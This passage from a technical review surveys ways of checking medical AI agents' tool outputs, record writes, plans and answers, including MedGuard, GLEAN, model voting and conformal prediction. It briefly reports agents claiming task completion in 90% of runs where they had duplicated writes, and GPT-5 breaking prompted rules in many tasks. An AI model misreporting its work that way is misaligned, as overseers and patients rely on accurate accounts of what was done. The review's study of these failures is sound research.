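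The experiment also has to separate the effect of dependence between steps from the effect of the run's length. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) found that accuracy fell by about 43%, averaged over models, as arithmetic procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, but this comparison alone doesn't show why. In a suitable control, the agent would make the same number of calls with a similar amount of text in its context, but every call would start from correct data. If accuracy falls just as much in the control, inherited errors did not cause the drop.

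Sinha and colleagues came closest to this design by controlling both the number of turns and the errors in the record, but they used running sums instead of tools. In the medical benchmark MedCTA, Ashraf and colleagues supplied the correct next tool at each step, which controls the choice of tool but not the accuracy of its output.

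## Rule-based checks on tool returns and record changes

A check tests an intermediate or final output before a later step or a person uses it. The simplest checks are fixed rules in ordinary code, which need no judgement by a model and always give the same result for the same output.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the safety requirements for three agents: an airline assistant, an in-car assistant and an assistant for electronic patient records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, and 88 of those needed only simple checks, such as comparing two fields before a call. Code could enforce a smaller share of the patient-record assistant's requirements, 34 of 57. Fixed rules could not enforce requirements such as the one not to invent information.

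The team then tested GPT-5 on 300 patient-record tasks, with the rules in its prompt. In 23 to 39% of the tasks, depending on how the tools were set up, it still broke at least one of the 23 rules the team had programmed. Blocking the forbidden calls in software prevented all of these violations by design, and 67% of the tasks succeeded, compared with 59 to 64% without the blocks. Language models had written the rules, so a real hospital's rules may be different. The team left out ten enforceable rules because those rules needed a medical expert, for example to list the suitable dosage units for each drug.

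### What rules can catch in the chest CT chain

The table applies seven kinds of check to the chest CT example. The numerical limits are invented, and the last row assumes that the agent is also allowed to order a follow-up scan.

| Check | Rule | Error it stops | Error it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and range | Scores lie between 0 and 1, nodule diameters between 1 and 30 mm | A diameter of 80 mm | A blood vessel reported as an 8 mm nodule |
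| Patient identity | The record number matches at every step | A scan under another patient's number | Another patient's scan under this patient's number |
| Date | The scan comes from the current examination | Last year's scan | An old scan with a wrong date |
| Units | Every length has a unit | A diameter of "0.8" with no unit | A 6 mm nodule measured as 8 mm |
| Image series | The images are cross-sections of the chest | A low-detail planning image | A series with a false label |
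| Completeness | No slice is missing | A gap in the middle of the lungs | A complete scan from which the denoiser removed a nodule |
| Requested change | The record contains exactly one new, correct order | An order that never arrived | A correct order for a nodule that doesn't exist |

Software can easily compare record numbers, but language models often fail to do so correctly. In *Clinical Agents Don't Care* (2025), researchers altered the identifying details of one visit before agents copied diagnosis codes into patient records. GPT-4.1 flagged a complete swap with another patient's details in 17.4% of runs and never detected a one-digit change in the record number. These models are now old, but a hospital has no reason to leave this comparison to a language model.

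A scan stored under the wrong patient will still pass every later comparison of record numbers, so a matching number does not prove that the scan belongs to the patient. *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* (2024) cites a hospital that misfiled 0.075% of its radiographs on average.

Choosing the right images is harder because one CT examination can produce several series with different orientations, sharpness and use of contrast agent. *Enrichment of lung cancer computed tomography collections with AI-derived annotations* describes rules for finding a usable series. All slices must have the same orientation and pixel spacing, no two may overlap, and the distance between neighbouring slices must be constant. The rules also exclude planning images. When several series remained, the software took the first in the list, which may not be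 the best for finding nodules.

These rules depend on the header, the information about the patient and scanner settings that accompanies each image. Wen, Quinsten and colleagues (2026) found in *A Multi-Model, Pixel-Native Framework for Automated Computed Tomography Series Labeling and Characterization* that the headers of 42.9% of the series from their own hospital and 92.9% of those from an outside collection had no information about contrast agent. A rule that requires this field would reject most of the outside series.

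A header can also be wrong even when it is complete. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) reports that 12,580 of 22,274 image descriptions named the direction of the X-ray. Anyone relying on these descriptions would have labelled 364 side views as frontal.

### Confirming a change to the record

Suppose the agent orders a follow-up scan and the connection times out. The agent gets the same error whether the order never arrived or the record system saved it and the reply got lost. If the agent sends the order again, the patient may get two scans, and if it doesn't, the patient may get none.

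Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, recommend testing a postcondition, a statement that must be true if the action worked. For the follow-up scan, it could be

order exists ∧ patient matches ∧ examination = chest CT ∧ date = requested date

A check that tests only whether an order exists would accept an order with no date. Dx-Rx applies a similar idea to images by measuring an artefact before and after each repair.

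The test can return true, false or unknown. The software sends the order again only if the result is false. If the result is unknown, for example because the record system is slow to show new entries, the software waits and tests again. Mansoor and colleagues tried this method with one small model on two simulated office tasks. It reduced duplicate actions and left the success rate about the same.

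### MedToolFault and MedGuard

*MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive medical test of such checks. MedToolFault is a benchmark that introduces faults into an agent's tools while the agent works on simulated patient records. MedGuard is software between the agent and the tools that tries to detect and repair the damage. The main test has 255 tasks, 60 of which require a change to a record. The benchmark applies only the relevant faults to each task, for a total of 806 fault tests per model configuration.

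| Fault class | What happens | What MedGuard does | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface drift | The server rejects the old name of a search field | Looks up the new name and corrects the request | 152 |
| Temporary failure | The server returns an error | Repeats the read a limited number of times | 255 |
| Stale or incomplete data | The tool returns an outdated measurement | Reads the main record, including all its pages | 71 |
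| Wrong patient | The tool returns another patient's data | Compares patient references and reads again | 104 |
| Conflicting source | The tool returns a preliminary value | Looks for the final value in the main record | 104 |
| Uncertain write | A write times out, with or without being saved | Compares the record before and after | 120 |

A run counts as a safe success if the answer is correct, the record contains the required changes and the agent made no forbidden ones. Zhan and colleagues tested nine configurations of eight small open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Without MedGuard, the agents failed 32.2 to 67.8% of the fault tests on tasks that the same configuration had solved without faults.

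The table shows the rate of safe success. The last column covers only the tasks that a configuration had solved without faults and weights them equally, so it is not the difference between the two columns before it.

| Configuration | No faults | Faults | Faults with MedGuard | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 20.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2% | 47.5% | 75.6% | 21.9 |
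| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.1% | 29.5% | 52.6% | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.0% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-8B without thinking | 52.9% | 22.8% | 43.4% | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B with thinking | 87.8% | 44.8% | 88.6% | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 20.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 15.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 32.5 |

Some of the gains are based on few tasks. Llama, for example, had solved only 34 of the 255 tasks without faults. For Qwen2.5-14B, the gain over all tasks was not clearly above zero.

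To handle a write that times out, MedGuard searches the record for matching entries before the write and again after the error. If B is the set of entries before and A the set after, the new entries are N = A \ B. MedGuard then follows three rules:

- If N contains exactly one entry, the write worked, and MedGuard does not repeat it.
- If N is empty, MedGuard sends the write once more.
- If N contains several entries or the search fails, MedGuard leaves the outcome open.

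Each configuration had 60 tests in which the record system saved the write before the timeout. With MedGuard, no configuration produced duplicates in these tests. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode produced five duplicates without MedGuard and 51 when the software simply repeated failed calls. An agent can also avoid duplicates without completing the task. Llama and Phi produced none even without MedGuard, although they performed poorly overall.

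Zhan and colleagues also tested whether instructions alone were enough. "Informed" agents received a checklist for verifying patients, data and writes, and could use the same tools as MedGuard. In a third condition, the software supplied the evidence from the record but left the decision to the agent.

| Safe success under faults | No help | Instructions | Evidence only | MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
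| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 51.2% | 56.7% | 71.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0% | 59.9% | 57.6% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% | 92.2% |

MedGuard did clearly better than instructions with these three models, but the difference was uncertain with Llama, the fourth model tested. The evidence-only results suggest that the benefit comes mainly from letting software act on the evidence, since these small models often failed to use it. With the same three models, MedGuard also kept its lead over agents without help when every agent was limited to 12 tool calls, counting those made by MedGuard, so extra calls don't fully explain the lead.

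MedGuard's advantage over instructions was not clear on 100 questions that only required reading another collection of patient records. In 500 fault tests, GPT-OSS answered 133 correctly without help, 175 with instructions and 187 with MedGuard. The difference between instructions and MedGuard could have been due to chance for all four models.

### Where MedGuard fails

A higher success rate did not always make the records safer. Zhan and colleagues call a record state unsafe if it contains a forbidden change, such as a duplicate, an unnecessary order or an entry for the wrong patient. Each configuration had 202 fault tests that required a change. In these tests, unsafe states fell from 36 to 13 with Qwen3.5 and from 67 to 5 with Gemma, but rose from 125 to 174 with Llama and from 22 to 71 with Phi. They also rose with two other configurations. This may be because MedGuard helps a weak model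 get past an error and write to the record, but doesn't test whether the model has chosen the right change.

The same conflict appeared in a set of tasks with altered clinical conditions. Ministral's success rate rose by 22.9 percentage points, but its unsafe states increased from 172 to 307 in the 504 tests that required a change.

On another set of tasks, which required the agents to apply rules to the second collection of records, Qwen3.5's successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. Even without faults, its successes fell from 125 to 69 out of 138. Its unsafe states fell from 12 to zero, so the hospital would see an improvement if it counted only unsafe states. GPT-OSS's successes on the same tasks rose from 519 to 726.

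Qwen3.5 may have done worse because MedGuard replaced detailed error messages about invalid requests with a general statement that verification had failed. In the run logs, the agent then repeated the invalid requests and never made the required change. Hong and colleagues' software returned the reason for each block, which they think helped agents find a permitted alternative. Zhan and colleagues did not test a version of MedGuard that keeps the original messages.

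MedGuard's comparison of records also relies on new entries being visible immediately and on nobody else adding similar ones. In one test, the record system saved a write but temporarily hid it from the next search. MedGuard treats an empty N as a failed write and sends the write again. All 60 cases failed with each of the four models tested. When another program added a matching entry at the same time, GPT-OSS succeeded in 60 of 120 cases with MedGuard, compared with 3 without it.

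Some of MedGuard's benefit against temporary failures may also come from the design of the test, because MedGuard's own preliminary search could receive the error before the agent made its request. When the team placed the error on the agent's request instead, GPT-OSS did 2.8 percentage points worse with MedGuard than without it. Zhan and colleagues conclude that their results don't show MedGuard is ready to authorise clinical actions without human oversight.

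### Writes that arrive late

Stronger models don't solve the timing problem. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking the record can't always prevent duplicates. Suppose an order times out. It may never take effect, or it may still be on its way and take effect after a delay δ. An agent that reliably completes the task in the first case has to resend the order within some time T. If δ is longer than T, the agent has seen the same record in both cases by then, so it also resends the delayed order and the patient gets the order twice.

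Li measured the effect in simulated services such as billing and email. The six strongest models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated 0.5% of writes when the service had already saved the write but its reply was lost, and 56% when the write arrived late. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

Waiting before checking helps if the maximum delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, checking after two minutes gave 99% correct results. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, checking after an hour gave only 84%.

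A better solution is an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to an intended action. The service carries out at most one action per key, so the agent can safely repeat a request with the same key. When every write in Li's test accepted such a key, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the second attempt.

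In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called a second key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called the second key a "Candidate recovery key". The harness should therefore create the key and keep it fixed.

If a hospital's record system doesn't accept keys, passing an uncertain write to a person may be safer than relying on a search. In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated fewer writes when they couldn't read the record (13%) than when they could (28 to 31%). When they couldn't read it, they usually asked a human operator.

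### Checking the plan before it runs

Software can also detect some errors before the first tool call. In Harikumar (2026), in *PlanCompiler*, a language model chooses components from a fixed list and fills in their parameters. Ordinary code then tests whether:

- every component exists
- every connection refers to a component in the plan
- each output has the type that the next component accepts
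- the plan contains no loops
- no component is unconnected
- every component after the first has exactly one input
- all required parameters are present

If the plan passes, the software turns it into a program and runs it without calling the language model again. PlanCompiler succeeded on 278 of 300 data-processing tasks, while GPT-4.1 succeeded on 202 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 187 when they wrote the whole program themselves. However, the test suited PlanCompiler's components. About 45% of GPT-4.1's failures occurred because it gave a column of counts the wrong name, and PlanCompiler's counting component always uses the required name.

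The code rejected nine of PlanCompiler's 22 failed plans because the types didn't match, so these tasks stopped before producing a wrong result. The other 13 plans passed all seven tests and ran normally, but their output lacked a required column. The planner had written its own database query for the counts instead of using the counting component, and the code did not check what queries contained.

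In medical chains, the value of type checks depends on how specific the types are. If every scan has the type "image", an agent can remove the skull from a brain scan twice, as some of Erdur and colleagues' agents did. With separate types for scans with and without a skull, the software would reject the second removal. It could also use types to require an organ outline before a volume measurement.

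PlanCompiler's current design is too limited for the chest CT chain. Each component can take only one input and be used only once per plan, so a plan can't run the nodule detector on both the original and denoised scans and compare the results. PlanCompiler also fixes the whole plan in advance, while a medical agent often has to choose its next tool based on the last result. A developer could instead apply the same tests to each new call.

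### Measuring where a finding lies

A rule can also calculate part of the answer. *A Modular Agent for Reliable and Auditable Spatial Relation Verification* (Abel, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Ulm that answers questions such as "Is the liver left of the spleen?" about a single CT slice. A parser, with a language model as backup, extracts two organs and a relation from the question. A detector then draws a box around each organ, and a fixed rule compares the positions of their centres.

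The system with Qwen2-VL answered 94.1% of 938 questions correctly, compared with 51.6% for Qwen2-VL alone, which is close to chance. Qwen2-VL is a small, older model, so the gap may be narrower with current models.

Of the system's 55 errors, 28 occurred because the detector placed an organ inaccurately, 12 because it missed one, and 15 because the system misread the question. None came from the geometric rule. Since Abel and colleagues report no invalid outputs, the system apparently answered yes or no even when the detector had missed an organ. A completeness check could have returned "unknown" in those 12 cases.

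In the chest CT chain, a similar tool could check whether a reported nodule lies inside the outline of the lungs. If the outline is accurate, this check would reject a nodule with coordinates in the liver. It would miss the error if the detector mistook a blood vessel inside the lung for a nodule.

### Well-formed and true outputs

Harikumar distinguishes a plan's structural correctness, which the seven tests can establish, from its semantic correctness, which means that it does what the task requires. The same distinction applies to tool returns. "Solid nodule, 8 mm, right upper lobe" is structurally correct if the fields are complete and the values permitted, but semantically correct only if the patient has that nodule.

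A rule can use only the information it receives. If a tool returns the same type, size, score and location for a real nodule and for a vessel misread as a nodule, any rule based on those four fields must accept both or reject both. This is why silent failures pass so many format checks.

Stricter limits can catch more false outputs, but they also stop true ones. Suppose a rule flags every nodule whose volume has more than doubled in a year. It would catch the measuring error that made a stable 6 mm nodule appear to be 8 mm, but it would also flag a real, fast-growing cancer. The software should therefore send flagged findings to a radiologist instead of deleting them.

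Rules can be too strict to use. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used language models to turn Hong and colleagues' 88 written requirements into code, including bans on backdating entries and on handling two patients in one session. They applied the rules to recorded runs in which Hong and colleagues' software had already blocked forbidden calls. The rules would have stopped 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues did not measure whether the blocked changes were correct, but they warn that developers may switch off protections that interfere too often.

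## Learned verifiers, second opinions and abstention

Fixed rules can't catch a false output that looks true, so other checks estimate how likely an output is to be right, for example by having a model score each step or by comparing several answers. When the estimate falls below a threshold set by the developer, the agent abstains, meaning that it declines to answer and passes the case to a person.

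### The arithmetic of a check

Two rates describe a check. The catch rate c is the share of wrong outputs that it flags, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of correct outputs that it flags by mistake. If a share π of all outputs is wrong, then

share flagged = πc + (1 − π)f

wrong among the flagged = πc / [πc + (1 − π)f]

wrong among the passed = π(1 − c) / [π(1 − c) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose 13.4% of the chest CT chain's reports are wrong, close to the 13.9% in the invented example with repair. If a check catches 70% of the wrong reports and mistakenly flags 10% of the correct ones, it flags 18% of all reports, and 52% of those are wrong. Of the reports that pass, 4.9% are wrong.

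A hospital could add a second check with the same rates and flag a report if either check does. If the two checks miss errors independently, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 30% still get through, because the second check catches no additional errors.

| Per 10,000 reports | One check | Two independent checks | Two checks with the same blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
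| Wrong reports flagged | 938 | 1,219 | 938 |
| Correct reports flagged | 866 | 1,645 | 866 |
| Wrong reports passed | 402 | 121 | 402 |
| Share of reports flagged | 18.0% | 28.6% | 18.0% |
| Wrong among the passed | 4.9% | 1.7% | 4.9% |

Two real checks fall somewhere between missing errors independently and missing exactly the same ones. If each check misses a fraction m of the errors and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss m² + ρm(1 − m) of the errors. With m = 30% and ρ = 0.5, both miss 19.5%.

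### Scoring each step against clinical guidelines

Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, built a verifier called GLEAN for agents that diagnose patients from hospital records. After the agent has reached a diagnosis, GLEAN retrieves clinical guidelines for that diagnosis. A language model then receives one step of the run, the steps before it and a guideline, and has to answer YES or NO to whether the step is appropriate and consistent with the guideline. GLEAN uses the probabilities of the two answers instead of the answer itself:

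s = P(YES) / [P(YES) + P(NO)]

It converts each score to log-odds, which are 0 at s = 0.5 and positive above it, and adds them up over the T steps. Each step counts half as much as the next one, because the agent has little information early on:

S = Σₜ 0.5^(T−t) · log(sₜ / (1 − sₜ))

Suppose three steps score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. Then S = 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.5 × 0 + 2.20 = 2.54. GLEAN uses logistic regression, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(wS + b))), to convert this sum into a probability that the diagnosis is correct. It estimates w and b from 100 runs with known outcomes. If w were 0.6 and b were −0.5, the probability would be 74%. When GLEAN has several guidelines, it uses the average and the lowest score at each step.

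If the result is too uncertain, GLEAN retrieves another guideline and scores the steps against guidelines for two rival diagnoses. A high score on a guideline for a rival diagnosis lowers the original score, since the steps may fit several diseases equally well.

Zhang and colleagues tested GLEAN on patients with diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall), cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas). They used 2,000 runs for each of two agents, half of them with a wrong diagnosis. The table gives the AUROC for telling correct runs from wrong ones when Qwen3-30B was both the agent and the scoring model.

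| Method | Diverticulitis | Cholecystitis | Pancreatitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 16 runs | 0.913 | 0.849 | 0.823 |
| GLEAN, one guideline | 0.915 | 0.889 | 0.837 |
| GLEAN, three guidelines | 0.979 | 0.956 | 0.890 |
| GLEAN, three guidelines and extra checks | 0.986 | 0.958 | 0.906 |

The guidelines account for much of this. With the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and one guideline, AUROC was 0.857 with the full text, 0.757 with a short abstract and 0.632 with an empty placeholder. Logistic regression barely changed the ranking but reduced the calibration error from 0.223 to 0.036. GLEAN can also choose among several attempts. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 runs raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 58.9% to 78.3%, while choosing by agreement reached 70.0%.

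These results leave some doubt about how well GLEAN would work in a hospital. In the most confident half of the pancreatitis runs, 28.3% of the diagnoses were wrong even with the extra checks. Such a high error rate alongside an AUROC of 0.906 suggests that most of the pancreatitis runs, across both halves, ended in a wrong diagnosis.

The extra checks also had an advantage that a hospital wouldn't have, because Zhang and colleagues drew the rival diagnoses from the agent's answers for other patients with the same known disease. The rivals therefore probably often included the true diagnosis. Adding a guideline doesn't depend on this advantage, and alone it raised the smaller agent's overall AUROC from 0.914 to 0.932.

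GLEAN's probabilities would need recalibrating for a chain with a different error rate, just as a detector's scores do at a hospital where the disease is rarer. If half of the 100 calibration runs were wrong, as in the test runs, a score of 80% would correspond to about 96% in a chain where only 13.4% of results are wrong. Calibration also depends on the agent. When Qwen3-30B's verifier scored the smaller agent's runs, the calibration error was 0.117, compared with 0.042 for the smaller agent's own verifier.

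Like CHARM, GLEAN works only with text and can't compare a finding with the scan, so a run based on the false nodule can still score well.

### Agreement within one model

A cheaper check is to run the same model several times and treat agreement among its answers as a sign of confidence. Ding (2026, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected by running models 50 times per question. On difficult four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the 50-answer sets, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement in 62% of its sets and was wrong in 36% of those.

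Agreement was still a weak sign of correctness for every model and question set in the main analysis. These models are fairly old, but Ding found similar overconfidence in a smaller test of Claude models up to Opus 4.7. Repeated runs can reveal random errors, but not an error the model makes every time.

### The Six Sigma Agent's vote

Different models might be wrong about different things. Patel and colleagues rely on this in the Six Sigma Agent, which divides a task into small actions and has models such as GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash carry out each action five times in total. Software groups answers with similar meanings, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as votes for the same answer. If the largest group has at least 60% of the votes, a language model picks the best answer from it. Otherwise, the software requests four more answers at a time, up to 13 in total.

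If each answer is wrong with probability p and errors are independent, the probability that most of n answers are wrong is

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = ⌈n/2⌉ to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With p = 5%, five answers give an error rate of 0.116%. For 13 answers, Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million actions on business documents and support tickets. Their appendix derives this figure from the formula, so it is a calculation and not a count of observed errors. The formula actually gives about 1 per million.

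The voting rule wouldn't reach either figure in every case, even with independent errors. At least four of the first five answers would be wrong in about 30 of every million actions. If those wrong answers matched, they would have enough votes to win, and the software would not request more answers.

### How often different models err alike

The assumption of independence matters far more. Patel and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.08 between errors of different model families, and they give a formula for this case:

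P(correlated) = (1 − ρ) · P(independent) + ρp

The paper treats a share ρ of the actions as ones where all the models are right or wrong together. If ρ = 0.08 and each model's error rate p is 5%, the overall error rate is at least 0.4%, however many models vote. That is 4,000 errors per million, over a thousand times the reported figure. The paper states that 11 answers could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still meet the standard, but solving the formula correctly for 13 answers gives a limit of about 0.00005.

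Later measurements found much higher correlations. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The errors of ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21.

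A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes:

n(effective) = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The three strong models count as about 1.4 independent votes and the ten judges as 3.5. As the number of models grows, this count approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation (ρ) of 0.56 even an unlimited number of models would count as fewer than two votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit from the variance of the vote.

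In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

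The table applies Patel and colleagues' formula to these correlations, with 13 answers that are each wrong 5% of the time.

| Correlation | Measured by | Errors per million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assumed | 1 |
| 0.08 | Patel and colleagues | 4,000 |
| 0.21 | Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10,500 |
| 0.39 | Kohli | 19,500 |
| 0.56 | Hossain and colleagues, strong models | 28,000 |

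A single model would make 50,000 errors per million, so voting still helps in this calculation, though far less than it would if the models' errors were independent. The correlations come from judging text and may be lower for simple actions such as reading an amount from an invoice. Mistakes in the reference answers could also explain part of the correlation, because several accurate models would be marked wrong on the same items.

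Other tests also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

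Choosing less similar models can reduce the overlap in their errors. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the correlation between the errors of strong and small models was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six strong ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three strongest models alone reached 93.3%, so a panel with more independent errors can still be less accurate.

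Agreement is still useful as a filter. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them, which is well above their overall accuracy but below the 99.99% expected from independent voters. In the chest CT chain, a detector that runs on the original scan is still a better second opinion than more models that all receive the denoised scan.

### Carrying uncertainty from step to step

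A check at the end of the chain has less information if earlier steps did not pass on their uncertainty. Two methods, SAUP and UProp, track uncertainty along a run. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) explains that SAUP gives more weight to the uncertainty of pivotal steps, while UProp separates the current step's uncertainty from the uncertainty inherited from previous steps. Both estimate risk, but neither determines how the agent should revise its answer.

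Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, developed a method that also revises the answer. The first step passes on several candidate answers instead of one. Each has a weight wᵢ and a vector taken from the language model's internal activations, which keeps some of the information behind that candidate. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network calculates a change Δᵢ for each candidate. In its simplest form, the update is

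wᵢ(new) ∝ wᵢ(old) · exp(Δᵢ)

and the software rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose the detector's result becomes "nodule" with weight 0.6, "blood vessel" with 0.3 and "other" with 0.1. The original scan then provides evidence for a vessel, with changes of −1, +1 and 0. The new weights are 0.19, 0.72 and 0.09, so the answer changes to "blood vessel". If the first step had passed on only the word "nodule", the next step would have had no second candidate to strengthen.

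Shi and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B on four sets of general questions. The first step received private evidence, and later steps received only its candidates and further evidence in stages. LProp separated right answers from wrong ones best in all eight combinations of model and question set. With Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy after rejecting the least certain 30% of answers was 91.9% for LProp and 81.6% for the best competing method. On questions that require several facts, the figures were 79.5% and 72.0%.

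None of these tasks was medical. LProp's candidates stay fixed after the first step, so if "blood vessel" is not among them, later evidence can only strengthen "other". LProp also needs the model's activations, which most commercial interfaces don't provide. SAUP and UProp need repeated sampling, token probabilities or labelled runs, which *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes as typically unavailable through such interfaces.

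The closest medical test covers only one hand-off, from a chest X-ray classifier to an agent running on GPT-5.1. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) ran the classifier 30 times per image with random parts of the network switched off. They treated a prediction as less certain the more the results varied. For each of eight findings, the agent had to accept the prediction or escalate it, for example to a radiologist.

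The agent escalated 63% of the wrong predictions when it received the predictions and their variation as numbers, and 79% when separate software had already converted those numbers into a flag for normal or elevated risk. Hauke and colleagues conclude that the expert model should do the numerical reasoning and give the agent a finished decision. In a longer chain, though, passing on only a flag would discard the alternative answers that LProp is designed to keep.

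### Choosing a threshold

Let q be the calibrated probability that an answer is wrong. If a wrong answer causes a loss L, a review uses resources worth r, and the reviewer would correct any error, the agent should abstain when qL > r, or equivalently when q > r/L. If L is 20 times r, the threshold is 5%. If q is poorly calibrated, the agent abstains at a different actual probability of error without anyone noticing.

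*MedHarness* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested abstention in an agent for medical images. GPT-5.4 gives a first answer, and software then decides whether to accept it, gather more evidence, repair it or withhold it. The 512 test cases consisted of skin photographs, retinal images and a clinical picture quiz. A version that always ran every check and never abstained gave 373 right answers and 139 wrong ones. MedHarness gave 367 right answers and 74 wrong ones, and withheld 71. Accuracy among the released answers rose from 72.9% to 83.2%.

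Almost all the benefit came from the retinal images. The published percentages imply that MedHarness withheld answers on 64 of the 171 retinal cases, and that wrong answers across the 171 fell from 85 to 21 while right answers stayed at 86. It withheld answers on 7 skin cases and no quiz cases. On the quiz, it gave 32 wrong answers, compared with 29 for the version with every check.

Abstention may not separate wrong answers from right ones as cleanly with other models. With Grok 4.5 in place of GPT-5.4, MedHarness withheld its answer in 93 cases. Compared with running every check, it gave 58 fewer wrong answers but also 35 fewer right ones.

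### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a threshold to produce a set of possible answers that is mathematically guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For the nodule detector, the developer needs labelled scans that were not used in training. Each scan gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to the correct label, so a high score means a bad prediction. With n scans and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score.

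With 99 scans and α = 10%, this is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.62. If a new scan has a nodule probability of 0.43, the score is 0.57 for "nodule" and 0.43 for "no nodule". Both are below 0.62, so the set contains both labels and the agent abstains. If the nodule probability is 0.20, "nodule" has a score of 0.80, which is above 0.62, so the set contains only "no nodule" and the agent gives that answer.

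The guarantee holds because the new scan's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, if there are no ties. This requires the new scan and the labelled ones to be exchangeable, like draws from the same population in random order. The detector doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, but an inaccurate one will produce many sets with both labels. A new scanner, a different group of patients or an updated denoiser can break the exchangeability assumption, and the software would still display "90%".

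Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers all scans together, including those on which the agent abstains, so the error rate among its answers can be higher. Suppose the agent abstains on 300 of 1,000 scans because their prediction sets contain both labels. Those sets always contain the correct label, so all 100 permitted errors can fall on the other 700 scans, in which case 14.3% of the agent's answers would be wrong.

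The guarantee also provides little assurance about rare findings. If 2% of scans contain a nodule, a set that always contains only "no nodule" is right 98% of the time but misses every nodule. Developers can avoid this by calculating a separate threshold from scans with nodules. But a useful 99% guarantee for those scans would need at least 99 of them, and at a 2% rate, finding that many means labelling about 5,000 scans.

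Guarantees for single steps also weaken when combined. If each of five steps produces a prediction set with a 95% guarantee of containing the true answer, the chance that all five sets contain it could be as low as 75%. A developer would do better to calibrate the chain's final result, and to recalibrate whenever a tool changes.

### How many cases people would review

Abstention reduces the agent's errors by moving work to people. The amount varies widely.

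| Setting | Passed to a person | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example, one check | 18.0% | 4.9% |
| MedHarness with GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 16.8% |
| MedHarness with Grok 4.5 | 18.2% | 27.0% |
| Kohli's panel, accepting only unanimous answers | 68.1% | 9.1% |

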